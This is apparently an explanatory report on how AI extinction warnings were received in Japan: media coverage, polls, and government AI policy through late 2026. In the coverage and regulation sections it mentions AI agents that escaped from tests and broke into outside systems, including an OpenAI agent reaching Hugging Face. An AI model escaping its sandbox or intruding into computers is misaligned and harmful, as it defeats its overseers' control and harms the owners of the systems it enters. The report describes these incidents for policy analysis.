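Through September, each of these reports followed an event abroad by five days or less. Several were translations, and news of the American company's prospectus reached Japanese readers through a London newspaper and then a French agency. Akahata and TV Asahi wrote their own articles, but about events in the United States. On 6 October, Toyo Keizai ran a guest article, *｢AIが私たちを滅ぼす｣著名研究者の警告から始まった『AI開発減速論』の現在地* (Taniguchi, 2026), that traces the whole slowdown debate back to Coxon. The headline calls him a "well-known researcher", but he had been in the field for three years and probably owed most of his fame to the post.

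Foreign news cannot be the whole explanation, because the news of 2023 was also foreign and came from much more eminent people. Kodansha's promotion with the headline "Superintelligence will not destroy humanity" also suggests another cause. It appeared on 10 September, only two days after Coxon resigned, and the book it promoted must have been in preparation for much longer. Somebody at Kodansha evidently thought the extinction claim was worth denying before most Japanese readers had heard of Coxon. Hayakawa's translation, on sale since April, may have been the reason.

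The timing of the break-ins explains why the subject lasted better than it explains why it took off. Gigazine reported the first one in July, and no comparable run of Japanese articles about extinction has turned up from the following six weeks. It reported the Gemini case on 24 September and two more OpenAI cases on 28 September, when Coxon's post was already old news. Toyo Keizai placed Taniguchi's article in a series on cybersecurity, and Mizutani guessed that "a run of cyberattacks" had made people think AI might be more frightening than they had supposed. He did not specify which attacks, so he may have meant those by ordinary criminals as well as those by AI agents that escaped from tests.

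Daily use of AI is the hardest of the three explanations to test. It spreads gradually, so it cannot explain why so many articles appeared in one particular week, but it might explain why people were ready to believe them. By 2026 many Japanese readers had a machine on their phones that could do a person's work, something most of them had to imagine in 2023. Eisaku Ide had already admitted in the Asahi that his reliance on AI felt a little creepy. But familiarity can also reassure people, and those who use a chatbot every day to write emails may find it hard to picture it killing anyone. Articles and posts cannot show which effect was stronger.

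## How worried are people in Japan?

People in Japan worry less about AI than Americans do, and they are less excited about it than most of their Asian neighbours. Both findings come from international surveys about AI in daily life, not human extinction. No Japanese poll asking directly about extinction has been found, so it is unknown how many people shared the fears that Japanese news sites reported in autumn 2026.

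### Weak feelings in both directions

Every year the market research company Ipsos asks people in about thirty countries whether products and services using AI "make me nervous" and, separately, whether they "make me excited". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, reproduces the wording. In the 2026 round, 47% of Japanese respondents were excited and 31% were nervous, according to a June press release, PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026).

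Japan's figures for excitement and nervousness are both low. Ipsos (2026) found that 83% of people in China and 74% in South Korea were excited, while 67% of Australians were nervous. On average, 64% of people across Asia-Pacific were excited and 52% were nervous, compared with 29% and 65% in North America. Nervousness was less than half as common in Japan as in North America.

Because Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, a person can report both or neither. In Thailand, 77% were excited and 61% nervous, which adds up to 138%, so at least 38% of respondents must have felt both. The Japanese figures add up to only 78%, so at least 22% of respondents reported neither feeling, and the share is higher if anyone reported both.

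The wording may have affected these results. The Japanese edition of the survey report, Ipsos (2024), translates "excited" as *wakuwaku* (ワクワク), which suggests a child's anticipation before a school trip. An adult who finds AI useful might hesitate to say that about software. The report translates "nervous" as *fuan* (不安), the word for "anxiety" in "AI anxiety". If the questionnaire used the same words, the 31% includes people with any sort of unease about AI products, which makes the low figure more striking.

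*AI Pessimism in Japan*, an essay from the Tokyo think tank Sasakawa Peace Foundation, calls Japanese opinion "strikingly pessimistic", but the pessimism it describes is mostly a lack of hope. It uses the 2024 Ipsos survey of over 23,000 adults, about 1,000 of them in Japan. Japanese respondents had little confidence that AI would improve their own lives or society within three to five years. People who expect AI to do very little for them can be pessimistic in this sense without fearing it. They may even be the hardest to alarm, because the extinction argument starts from the premise that AI will become enormously powerful.

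### Japan beside the United States

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Outside the United States, Pew surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 28,333 adults between 8 January and 26 April 2025, according to its report *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). Pew interviewed the Japanese respondents by phone. It asked Americans this question in June.

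The table shows the share of people in five countries who had a lot of trust or some trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively. The figures come from Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025), which covers 25 countries.

| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Trust own country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 41% |
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 44% |
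| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 70% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 55% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 37% |

In Japan, 28% of people were mainly concerned about AI and 16% were mainly excited. The gap was much wider in the United States, where 50% were mainly concerned and 10% mainly excited. Concern in Japan was also below the international median of 34%, while excitement matched the median of 16% (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Concern and excitement about AI*).

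The gap looks much smaller if the middle group is included. In Japan, 83% of people were at least as concerned as they were excited, compared with 88% in the United States. The Japanese are therefore not enthusiasts without worries, though far fewer of them than Americans said their worries outweighed their hopes. Someone who feels very little about AI could also choose "equally", and the Ipsos results suggest that this describes a fair number of people in Japan.

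In the same survey, 53% of Japanese respondents said they had heard or read "a lot" about AI, the highest share in any of the 25 countries, so ignorance of AI does not explain their views. The figure was 47% in the United States and 21% in South Korea. Pew did not ask what people had heard, and in Japan it may have been mostly about useful products, jobs and copyright.

### What a question about extinction looks like

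Two American polls from September 2026 show the kind of polling that is missing in Japan. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another question separated misuse from loss of control, which a general question about concern cannot do. It found that 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing the harm.

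The other poll, for the news site Politico, asked about likelihood. Landymore (2026) reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that about two thirds of over 2,000 adults saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were "almost certain" that it could. The two polls measure different things, because a person can be very concerned about an outcome they think has a one in a hundred chance of happening, as many people are about house fires.

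Questions about daily life are a poor substitute for either of these. Someone who enjoys using AI at work but fears that a later system will kill everyone could give Pew only one answer about daily life, which might not reflect that fear. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 73% were concerned about human survival. It is unknown whether a similar gap exists in Japan. A Japanese pollster would also have to choose between *zetsumetsu* and *metsubō*, and the choice might affect the answers.

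The closest thing to a Japanese survey question about loss of control is probably in a Waseda University study of risk perception, *人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査* (Tanibe 谷辺, 2026), which surveyed members of the public about the dangers they associate with AI. Respondents worried relatively little about their data being used to train AI, though this varied with the kind of data, such as social media posts or shopping records. Tanibe also looked at "unforeseen risks" (*sōteigai no risuku*, 想定外のリスク), which could cover anything from a strange mistake to a machine that nobody can control.

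People who thought of AI as something that makes decisions by following rules tended to worry more about these unforeseen risks. Toru Nishigaki, by contrast, used the same picture of AI to argue that machines cannot surpass people. Tanibe's respondents may have reasoned that a machine that only follows rules will do something stupid or harmful in situations the rules do not cover. If so, experts who try to calm the public by saying that AI merely follows its programming could make some people more nervous. This worry about rigid machines is quite different, however, from a fear that machines will outthink everyone.

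Other Japanese surveys concern regulation, relationships or use. In a Kyodo poll cited in the Sasakawa essay, nearly 70% of people wanted rules on the development of AI chatbots. Kyodo published the poll on 30 April 2023, the day before Geoffrey Hinton explained why he had left Google, so the warnings that May cannot have caused the result. The poll doesn't show what people wanted the rules to prevent, though copyright problems and false information are obvious guesses. NHK and the national dailies also run polls, and one of these may have included a question about extinction whose results are not widely known.

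### Does low use keep people calm?

Fewer people use AI in Japan than in many other rich countries. Jiji Press' *1 in 4 Believes AI Could Replace Friends, Family* (2 August 2026) reports on a communications survey in which 30.8% of respondents used generative AI such as ChatGPT. Washinmura's *Survey Finds Around 40% in Japan Use Generative AI at Least Monthly* (2026) gives a higher figure, from the market researcher Cross Marketing. Cross Marketing surveyed people aged 15 to 69, so the absence of older people may explain some of the difference.

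The gap is wider at work. The Sasakawa essay cites an OECD report in which about 19% of Japanese employees used AI in their jobs, compared with 30% to 55% in the other countries with comparable data. When a government survey asked people why they did not use generative AI, 40% said it was not necessary in their lives and slightly more said they did not know how to use it.

People who rarely encounter a technology seem likely to worry less about it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, offers some support for this. It surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Compared with an earlier study of 17 countries from before ChatGPT's release, people had become more worried and less trusting as more of them used AI, according to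 the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. News about AI also changed a great deal in those years, so the worry may have come from the news instead.

Comparisons between individuals suggest the opposite. Poushter and colleagues found that people who use the internet less often tend to be more concerned about AI. In Tanibe's study, people who felt that AI was close to their own lives were more willing to let companies use their data. In an online survey of 1,442 generative AI users in February 2026, Japan's Consumer Commission, a government advisory body, found that over half trusted the technology (Consumer Commission, *生成ＡＩ利用者の利用実態に関するアンケート結果*, 2026). The commission questioned equal numbers of men and women in each age group from the teens to the over-70s, so its sample does not match the population of users. People who distrust AI are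 also less likely to use it.

Japan has low AI use but is one of the less worried countries, the opposite of what we would expect if using AI makes people more comfortable with it. Low use seems to explain the lack of excitement better than the lack of fear. It might still explain some of both if many people think AI has little to do with them. The 40% who said they did not need it and the Japanese respondents who told Ipsos they were neither excited nor nervous would be consistent with that.

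### Neutral answers

Japanese survey respondents have a reputation for choosing the middle option, and parts of the Pew survey support this. When Pew asked how much they trusted various governments to regulate AI, 27% of Japanese respondents were not sure about the United States and 37% were not sure about the European Union, the highest shares in the survey for both. 21% were not sure about their own country, compared with 9% of Americans.

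But the habit cannot explain everything. Asked about China, 39% of Japanese respondents said they had "no trust at all", so they were willing to be blunt when they had a firm opinion. Germans chose "equally concerned and excited" almost as often as the Japanese did (53% against 55%), which suggests that people can choose this answer for reasons other than politeness.

Among respondents who took a side, Americans were still much more likely than Japanese people to be worried. In Japan, 44% of respondents took a side and 28% leaned toward concern, which is 64% of those who took a side. In the United States, 60% took a side and 50% leaned toward concern, or 83%. This comparison would be misleading if the Japanese respondents who chose the middle answer were hiding more worry than excitement, which a phone survey cannot rule out. An anonymous questionnaire with no middle option would be a better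 test.

### Trust, workers and robots

Trust in regulation is a weak explanation for Japan's relatively low concern. Only 41% of people in Japan trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, well below the 25-country median of 55% and no higher than the share who trusted the United States to do it. Germans were about as concerned as the Japanese, even though 70% of them trusted their government on AI. Americans trusted their government about as much as the Japanese trusted theirs, but were far more concerned. The Sasakawa essay uses low trust to explain why the Japanese are gloomy about AI. It argues that people distrust the government and big companies, which promote AI, and that this distrust spreads to the technology. That could explain low hopes, but one would expect it to increase fear too.

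Japan's labour shortage might make people welcome machines that people elsewhere see as rivals. The foreword to *ＡＩの職場導入による働き方への影響等に関する調査（労働者 Webアンケート）結果* (2025), a survey of workers by the government-backed labour institute JILPT, lists relief from labour shortages among the expected benefits of AI, along with higher productivity and safer workplaces. It also warns about inequality, surveillance of employees and harm to their mental health.

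Workers seem less reassured. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation cites a Mainichi report of May 2023 on a poll in which most people wanted to use AI at work but worried that it would take jobs. It also cites research by the economist Masayuki Morikawa, who found that younger workers and those without regular contracts were more afraid of losing their jobs to AI. An office worker on a temporary contract can have good reason to worry even when the country is short of nurses and lorry drivers. Italy is another problem for this explanation. Its population is also among the oldest in the world, yet 50% of Italians were mainly concerned about AI, the same as in the United States. The comparison is imperfect because young people have had more trouble finding work in Italy than in Japan.

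Foreign writers often say that the Japanese are relaxed about AI because they grew up with friendly robots in comics and cartoons. Hiroshi Yamakawa suggested a similar reason why Japan was passive on AI risk. No survey found so far tests this idea directly. The closest is the Jiji poll of August 2026, which asked whether more advanced AI would replace people's friends and families in future. Just under 25% said it would and 65% said it would not. In every age group under 60, between 29% and 33% said it would, so the share among older people must have been much lower.

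This is ambiguous evidence about robots. Officials predicted in 2015 that AI would join households as "family members", and most people rejected the idea, although the word "replace" makes it sound like a loss. Some of those who said yes may have been dreading it. The age pattern fits the robot theory poorly, because people in their early sixties also grew up with *Astro Boy*, a cartoon about a kind-hearted robot boy that first appeared on Japanese television in 1963.

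Germany's results are a more serious problem for explanations that rely on something unique to Japan, such as its tradition of lovable robots. Germany has no comparable tradition, yet its answers to Pew's question about concern and excitement were within two points of Japan's on every option. The two countries may have reached similar numbers for different reasons, but anyone who favors such an explanation has to account for the similarity. Of the explanations here, indifference has the most support, but that support is only a few percentages that were not collected to test it.

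### Did the warnings change anything?

Pessimism about AI in Japan did not visibly jump after the warnings of 2023. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation compared the 2022 and 2024 Ipsos surveys and found that Japanese attitudes had become slightly less pessimistic. The pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement all came between those surveys, but so did the release of ChatGPT, which impressed many people and could have offset any alarm. A small group might also have become much more frightened without shifting the national average.

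Across the countries that Ipsos surveys, the share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. In 2026 the share fell in 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos had also surveyed the year before. These international totals do not show whether it rose or fell in Japan.

No survey measures how worried people in Japan were in autumn 2026. Ipsos published its Japanese results in June and Jiji reported its poll at the beginning of August, weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government regularly surveys residents to track changes in their awareness and knowledge of AI, but its latest report, *都民のAIに関する意識調査*, dates from February 2026. The articles about "AI anxiety" show that editors thought many readers were worried, and Kyohei Mizutani heard from some who were, but neither can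 replace a survey of a random sample.

The next Ipsos survey could give a first hint, because its result can be compared with the 31% who were nervous in 2026. If Ipsos again surveys about 1,000 people in Japan, a change of less than roughly four points could plausibly be due to chance. Even a large rise would be hard to interpret, because the question is about AI products and services. People could say they were nervous because they had read about Coxon or because a chatbot had given them bad tax advice.

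## How did the warnings fare beside a policy of promoting AI?

The Japanese government was already promoting AI when the extinction statement came out in May 2023, and the statement had little visible effect on its plans. Over the next three years, officials wrote a great deal about fraud, false information, copyright and cyberattacks, but very little about people losing control of AI. In late 2026 they began drafting binding safety duties for companies that offer the most capable systems. They cited hacking, terrorism and AI that behaves unexpectedly as the reasons, not human extinction.

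### Policy and warnings on one timeline

| Date | Warnings | Japanese policy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Pause letter | |
| 10 April 2023 | | Sam Altman meets Prime Minister Fumio Kishida |
| April 2023 | | Ruling party's AI white paper |
| 1 May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton explains why he left Google | |
| 11 May 2023 | | AI Strategy Council meets for the first time |
| 19–21 May 2023 | | G7 summit in Hiroshima |
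| 26 May 2023 | | Council's first list of issues |
| 30 May 2023 | Extinction statement | |
| February 2024 | | AI Safety Institute opens |
| 28 May 2025 | | Diet passes the AI Promotion Act |
| 23 December 2025 | | Cabinet adopts the first AI Basic Plan |
| 10 July 2026 | | Ministers approve a draft of the second plan |
| 8 and 12 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns; Dario Amodei calls for a slowdown | |
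| 28 October 2026 | | Working group begins to review the Act |
| 18 November 2026 | | Working group's outline of new duties and penalties |

Altman came to Tokyo seven weeks before he signed the extinction statement and told reporters that OpenAI was considering opening an office in Japan. So the government first met him, one of the statement's best-known signers, as a businessman with something to offer the country.

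The Liberal Democratic Party, which led the government, published its white paper the same month. In the summary, *AIホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), the party's project team called for a new national strategy, more AI development in Japan, and "thorough" use of AI by public offices. It quoted Yutaka Matsuo's view that AI would probably affect nearly all white-collar work. The risks it named were plausible falsehoods and sophisticated fakes, and it concluded that Japan should reconsider how much distance to keep from Western regulation.

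### The list of 26 May 2023

Kishida's government then created the AI Strategy Council, a panel of eight outside experts chaired by Matsuo. At its first meeting, Kishida said that AI had potential and risks and that the government must deal with both, Jiji Press reported. Cabinet Office (内閣府) staff gave the members a paper with some examples of the risks, including an AI that teaches people how to make weapons or commit fraud. The paper also included the question of whether Japan was behind in developing AI.

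The council produced its first list of issues four days before the extinction statement. Slides from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) reproduce its seven headings on risk:

- leaks of confidential information and misuse of personal data
- crime that is cleverer or easier to commit
- false information that destabilises society
- more sophisticated cyberattacks
- generative AI in schools
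- copyright infringement
- unemployment

None of these is about an AI acting against its makers' wishes. The text under the headings may mention the possibility in passing, but the council evidently did not rank loss of control among the main problems.

The extinction statement had not yet been published, but the council's members had had two months to read the pause letter and nearly four weeks to hear about Hinton. The idea was also known in Japanese policy circles. Ichikawa (市川, 2023) wrote in *第四次 AIブーム（ChatGPT）による世界の AIガバナンス制度の進化*, a Hitotsubashi University paper of 15 May, that unease and distrust about a future AGI were spreading again among the public.

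The official summary of the list, *AIに関する暫定的な論点整理（要旨）* (2023), suggests that the council was more interested in promoting AI. Its members compared generative AI to the internal combustion engine and thought Japan was especially well suited to it, partly because the Japanese have a positive image of robots and AI. They wanted a "bold strategy" so that Japan would not trail other countries again. They wrote that the government should deal with risks so that people could feel secure about the changes AI would bring.

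That last point became the basis of Japanese policy, which treats safety as a way to promote AI because people will use AI if they feel safe. This reasoning works well for leaked data and fraud, which put customers off, but less well for extinction, because a system might please its users for years before it did anything dangerous.

Sanae Takaichi, then the minister in charge of science and technology, attended the council's meeting that day, according to 内閣府's *第2回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023). She was prime minister by the time the government reconsidered its approach in 2026.

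### Hiroshima and the AI Safety Institute

Loss of control did appear in two international agreements that Japan helped to make. The first came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 leaders launched at their May 2023 summit. *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, an economy ministry presentation (Iino [飯野], 2024), records that the G7 had agreed on a policy framework by December 2023. The framework includes guiding principles for everyone who works with AI and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems.

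Under the code, developers should test for several grave dangers, including help with biological or nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves or train other models. Self-copying is a step in the extinction argument because an AI that can copy itself onto other computers is much harder to switch off, though the code does not mention extinction. The wording closely follows promises that American AI companies made to the White House in July 2023, which suggests that it came from Washington rather than Tokyo. Still, Japan chaired the talks and has promoted the code ever since.

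The second agreement was the declaration that Japan, 27 other countries and the European Union signed at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and mentioned "unintended issues of control". Britain announced an AI Safety Institute at the summit, and Japan opened an institute of the same name three months later. The Japanese institute's staff evaluate the safety of AI models and write guidance for companies.

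This is probably the clearest case of the 2023 warnings affecting a Japanese institution, although the effect was indirect. The British government was concerned enough about the dangers of advanced AI to hold a summit on them, and Japan followed its example. The new institute had no power to stop anyone from releasing a model.

Japanese officials still preferred guidelines to a law. Two ministries issued voluntary guidelines for businesses in April 2024. A month later, *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), by a team of officials, set out when a law might be better. The team wanted to maximise the benefits of AI and reduce its risks as far as possible, and it covered developers of high-risk AI under a separate heading. A further study, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), followed on 4 February 2025. In June, the minister responsible, Minoru Kiuchi, told the AI Strategy Council that the government had based its AI bill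 on that study (内閣府's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025)).

### A law without penalties

The AI Promotion Act took full effect on 1 September 2025. On its page about the Act, the Cabinet Office justifies it on the grounds that Japan lags in developing and using AI and that many people are anxious about the risks. The word for this anxiety is *fuan*, which the press used a year later in "AI anxiety". The law treats it mainly as a problem for a government that wants more people to use AI.

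The Act makes the prime minister head of an AI Strategy Headquarters that includes every minister, and requires the government to write a Basic Plan. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), an article on a small news site, explains the main provisions. Under Article 7, businesses that use AI are to cooperate with government measures. Under Article 16, the government can gather information about AI research and use, and analyse cases in which improper or inappropriate use has infringed people's rights. It can then give the businesses concerned "guidance, advice, information" and take other necessary measures. A business that ignores the advice faces no penalty under the Act, though other laws, such as the criminal code, still apply.

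If an AI agent escaped from a company's test and broke into a Japanese hospital's computers, the government could investigate and advise the company to improve its tests, but the Act would not let it fine the company for refusing to answer. If engineers caught the agent while it was escaping, there would be no victim, and it is less clear that officials could even ask for a report. One member of the 2026 working group raised this problem, noting that Article 16 is written for cases where someone's rights have already been harmed.

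This is a serious limitation for anyone worried about extinction, because action needs to come before the harm. It is also a problem for more ordinary dangers. The working group said that some companies, which it did not name, did not cooperate with government investigations under Article 16.

The Act can be strengthened through a supplementary provision, which requires the government to review how the law works as technology and international conditions change, and to take any measures it finds necessary. The government began using this provision within fourteen months of the law taking full effect.

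### The easiest country for AI

The Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. Its best-known aim is to make Japan *sekai de mottomo AI o kaihatsu, katsuyō shiyasui kuni* (世界で最もＡＩを開発・活用しやすい国), "the country where it is easiest in the world to develop and use AI". The official English version, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), translates this as "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The Japanese phrase is a more concrete promise that companies and users will face fewer obstacles in Japan than in other countries.

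Japan's first basic plan on AI groups its measures under using AI, developing it, governing it, and adapting society to it, in that order. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025), the plan warns that Japan trails even some countries with smaller economies and that the gap is widening, but also promises to balance innovation with risk management. In an earlier draft, Cabinet Office (内閣府) officials opened with the global race to develop AI and wrote that Japan must not start late.

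The case for this policy is strongest in the second plan, which the government drafted six months later. *人工知能基本計画（案）* (2026) describes a country with a shrinking population, weak investment and stagnant wages. The government wants AI to do work for which there are too few people, first through specialised software for fields such as medicine and then through robots. It set up an AI service called Gennai for 180,000 of its staff, and wants the public to take the same "just try using it" attitude. A footnote puts expected public and private investment by the 2040 fiscal year at 23.1 trillion yen for specialised AI, 10.5 trillion for AI in robots and other machines, and 68 trillion for the semiconductors they need.

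The draft is not complacent about risk. It names these dangers, among others:

- deepfakes, and the unauthorised use of people's faces and voices
- excessive dependence on AI
- lost jobs and greater inequality
- confusion about who is responsible when an AI agent does harm
- failures that spread from one system to another
- cyberattacks that an AI agent plans and carries out by itself
- terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear materials

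The words *zetsumetsu* (extinction), *metsubō* (downfall) and superintelligence do not appear in the document's account of the risks. *Seigyo* (制御, control) does appear, but it refers to safeguards that engineers should build into a model. The officials who wrote the document assumed that such safeguards would work if people built them. Stuart Russell argues that a sufficiently capable system might find a way around them.

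In one passage, officials list "AI creates AI" among recent advances, meaning that AI can now write useful software, and present it as a reason for Japan to speed up. The same development frightens people who warn of extinction. Two months later, TV Asahi's New York bureau chief cited it to explain why Amodei wanted to slow down.

The draft comes closest to addressing who is in charge when it discusses AI agents at work. A footnote distinguishes three arrangements, in which a person takes part in each task, leaves the task to AI and supervises the overall process, or keeps the lead and uses AI as a tool. These distinctions are useful to an office deciding who signs a contract, but all three arrangements assume that the AI accepts supervision.

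### Parliament and ministers on loss of control

Members of the Diet, Japan's parliament, knew about the technical problem behind the warnings when they passed the Act. The upper house's Cabinet Committee attached a resolution to the bill (*人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議*) asking the government to promote research on "AI alignment", so that AI follows human ethics, values and purposes.

Such resolutions do not bind the government, and the next item is a call for it to give full weight to the benefits of adopting AI as well as to minimising the risks. People can also want alignment research without expecting extinction, since an AI that gives rude or biased answers is misaligned too. But the request for alignment research went further than the council's 2023 headings.

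At the first meeting of the AI Strategy Headquarters on 12 September 2025, the internal affairs minister, Seiichiro Murakami, said that AI was advancing at "super speed" and that people had pointed to "the problem of humans becoming unable to control AI" and to its military use abroad. He recommended that the government study other countries carefully and gather highly specialised people before settling on a strategy. The foreign minister, Takeshi Iwaya, spoke about competition between countries and said Japan should lead international cooperation. The meeting lasted twenty minutes, according to the official minutes (議事概要, 2025).

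Murakami said others had raised the problem and did not mention extinction, but the remark shows that the idea had reached ministers almost a year before Coxon resigned. Only a systematic search of the parliamentary minutes could show whether a member of the Diet ever asked a minister directly about the downfall of humanity (人類滅亡), superintelligence (超知能) or uncontrollable AI (制御不能).

### Why the government reopened the law

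The government had already decided to review the Act by the time of the extinction talk in autumn 2026. When it published a draft revision of the Basic Plan that June, it was concerned about cyberattacks and powerful new models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, which relayed a Jiji report. On 10 July, Takaichi told the AI Strategy Headquarters that the government would review the Act and strengthen the AI Safety Institute to evaluate high-performance AI. The only specific misuse she named there was cyberattacks, according to a transcript from the Prime Minister's Office (首相官邸, 2026).

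That was two months before Coxon's post and twelve days before Gigazine reported that an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, so neither event can explain the original decision.

The government continued to promote AI through the autumn. On 22 October a new council on AI and digital reform met for half an hour under the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, as 日本時事新聞 reported. It planned to set out by the end of the year how Japan would use AI, and left the details of stronger AI governance until after New Year. The government was also inviting companies to report rules that hindered AI. On 26 October, officials showed Matsuo's expert panel a sketch of Japan in 2030, in which public support would reach people before they applied for it (日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026)).

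The working group on the law met for the first time on 28 October. Its seven members were three professors, two lawyers, the head of an AI company and a representative of the business federation Keidanren. Officials said people were increasingly worried that high-performance AI could put lives in serious danger if someone misuses it or it "behaves unexpectedly". Akihisa Shiozaki, a vice-minister, said it was no longer enough to argue about whether to tighten or loosen regulation.

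In its outline of 18 November, the group recommended new rules for the most capable systems only. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) sets out how they would work:

1. A company that offers such an AI service has to take measures to keep it safe.
2. It reports any serious harm to the government, which can also demand information when harm seems likely.
3. The government can recommend that the company improve its safety measures, and then order it to.
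4. The company faces a penalty if it refuses to report or comply.

The group called these penalties "indirect" because a company would be punished only if it defied the government, not simply for neglecting safety. The rules would cover foreign companies whose AI has a certain number of users in Japan, which matters because most of the strongest models are American.

The second step would fix part of the problem with Article 16, because officials could ask questions before anybody was hurt. But the outline may not cover the situation that worries Coxon and Amodei most. It applies to companies that provide AI as a service and takes account of how much people in Japan use it. A model that a company keeps for its own research has no Japanese users, but it could be the most dangerous one the company owns. The OpenAI agent that reached Hugging Face was being tested and was not on sale. Some members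 of the group had noticed that no existing law covers the development and testing of models, and the group may yet extend the duties to both.

The group also had not settled how powerful a system must be before the rules apply. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took at least 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, while California's threshold for a frontier model is ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>. One member warned that developers will need fewer calculations to reach the same ability in future, so Japan should also measure what a model can do. The outline gives no threshold, maximum penalty or date for a bill.

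Headlines soon made the plan sound more dramatic. Nippon.com published *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) on 27 November. Two days later the Chinese portal Sina carried a summary of a Kyodo report, *日本拟修改人工智能法：要求企业防范AI失控，违者将受处罚* (2026), under a headline about requiring companies to guard against AI going "out of control" (失控). The working group's phrase, AI that behaves unexpectedly, is much milder and could describe a software fault.

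The group wrote in its outline that it would be "not appropriate" to regulate the development or use of AI as such, and that Japan had "no need to change" its policy of promoting both. This position fairly clearly conflicts with Amodei's call for a slowdown and Coxon's for a temporary ban, though no link between the outline and the extinction warnings is known.

Another group of experts has been revising the list of AI risks in the business guidelines since August. It may decide whether loss of control gets its own heading, but officials had published none of the papers they gave the group at its first three meetings (日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026)).

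### Can promotion and safety go together?

The government's best argument is that a country needs AI expertise to make AI safe. Officials cannot evaluate a powerful model if nobody in Japan understands how to build one, and a country that depends on foreign companies has little leverage when they refuse to answer questions. A company that uses AI to find weaknesses in its own software can repair them before attackers exploit them. And Japan can help write international rules only if other countries regard it as a serious participant, which is one reason Takaichi wants to host an AI summit soon.

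This is a reasonable answer to people who think Japan should stay away from AI. Keeping AI out of Japanese hospitals and factories would not stop an American laboratory from building a superintelligence. Much of what the government promotes, such as robots that carry loads or software that fills in forms, also has little to do with that danger.

The argument is weaker for research that makes the most powerful systems even more powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that people are much closer to knowing how to build such a system than how to control it, so promoting both equally would not close the gap. The Basic Plan also measures Japan's success by how widely people use AI and how much companies invest. It would be easier to believe that safety matters equally if the government had similar targets for safety research.

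Some criticism in the working group was more practical. Members said that voluntary information-gathering worked in some places but not in others, and that it might be time to legally require companies to disclose certain things. They raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct penalties where public safety was at stake. They also asked what Japan could do about powerful models that anyone can download and whose makers are unknown. These complaints are consistent with Hiroshi Yamakawa's broader complaint that flexible regulation causes delays.

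Other members worried about too much regulation. Companies might hold back if they could not tell whether the rules applied to them, and Japanese companies would carry most of the burden if the government could not enforce the rules abroad.

The group heard from six AI companies on 11 November, and they disagreed about regulation. Anthropic's Japanese branch called voluntary efforts "insufficient" and supported binding rules for developers of the most advanced models, including a report on risks every six months. Google advised against a "rigid approach" and asked Japan not to impose requirements that companies must meet before releasing a model. SB Intuitions, a subsidiary of SoftBank, wanted the government to demand only the information it needed and to protect trade secrets.

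Eisaku Ide suspects that AI companies use regulation to keep out smaller rivals. Anthropic's support for new rules could raise that suspicion, but it asked for rules that would apply only to companies like itself, while Google wanted safety standards for businesses of every size. The documents that OpenAI's Japanese branch gave the group remain secret, so outsiders cannot compare its advice with Altman's support for the extinction statement.

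### Muted, influential or ignored?

One explanation for the warnings' quiet reception in Japan is that the policy of promoting AI muted them. The timing makes this plausible. Just before the extinction statement in 2023, the AI Strategy Council gave journalists an official list of seven problems, all easier to write about than extinction, so reporters covering AI policy would have had enough other material.

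But there is no evidence that officials discouraged coverage or that editors followed the council's lead. The events of September 2026 also count against this explanation. The government was promoting AI harder than ever, yet Japanese news sites published more about extinction than at any known time before, in response to a big foreign story. If the policy did mute coverage, the effect was too weak to prevent this.

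There is more evidence that the warnings influenced policy, mostly through other governments. Japan's AI Safety Institute was modeled on Britain's, and the Hiroshima code's line about models that copy themselves uses American wording. In Japan, the upper house committee asked for alignment research, and Murakami told his fellow ministers about loss of control. All of this happened before the autumn of 2026, and none of it slowed the promotion of AI.

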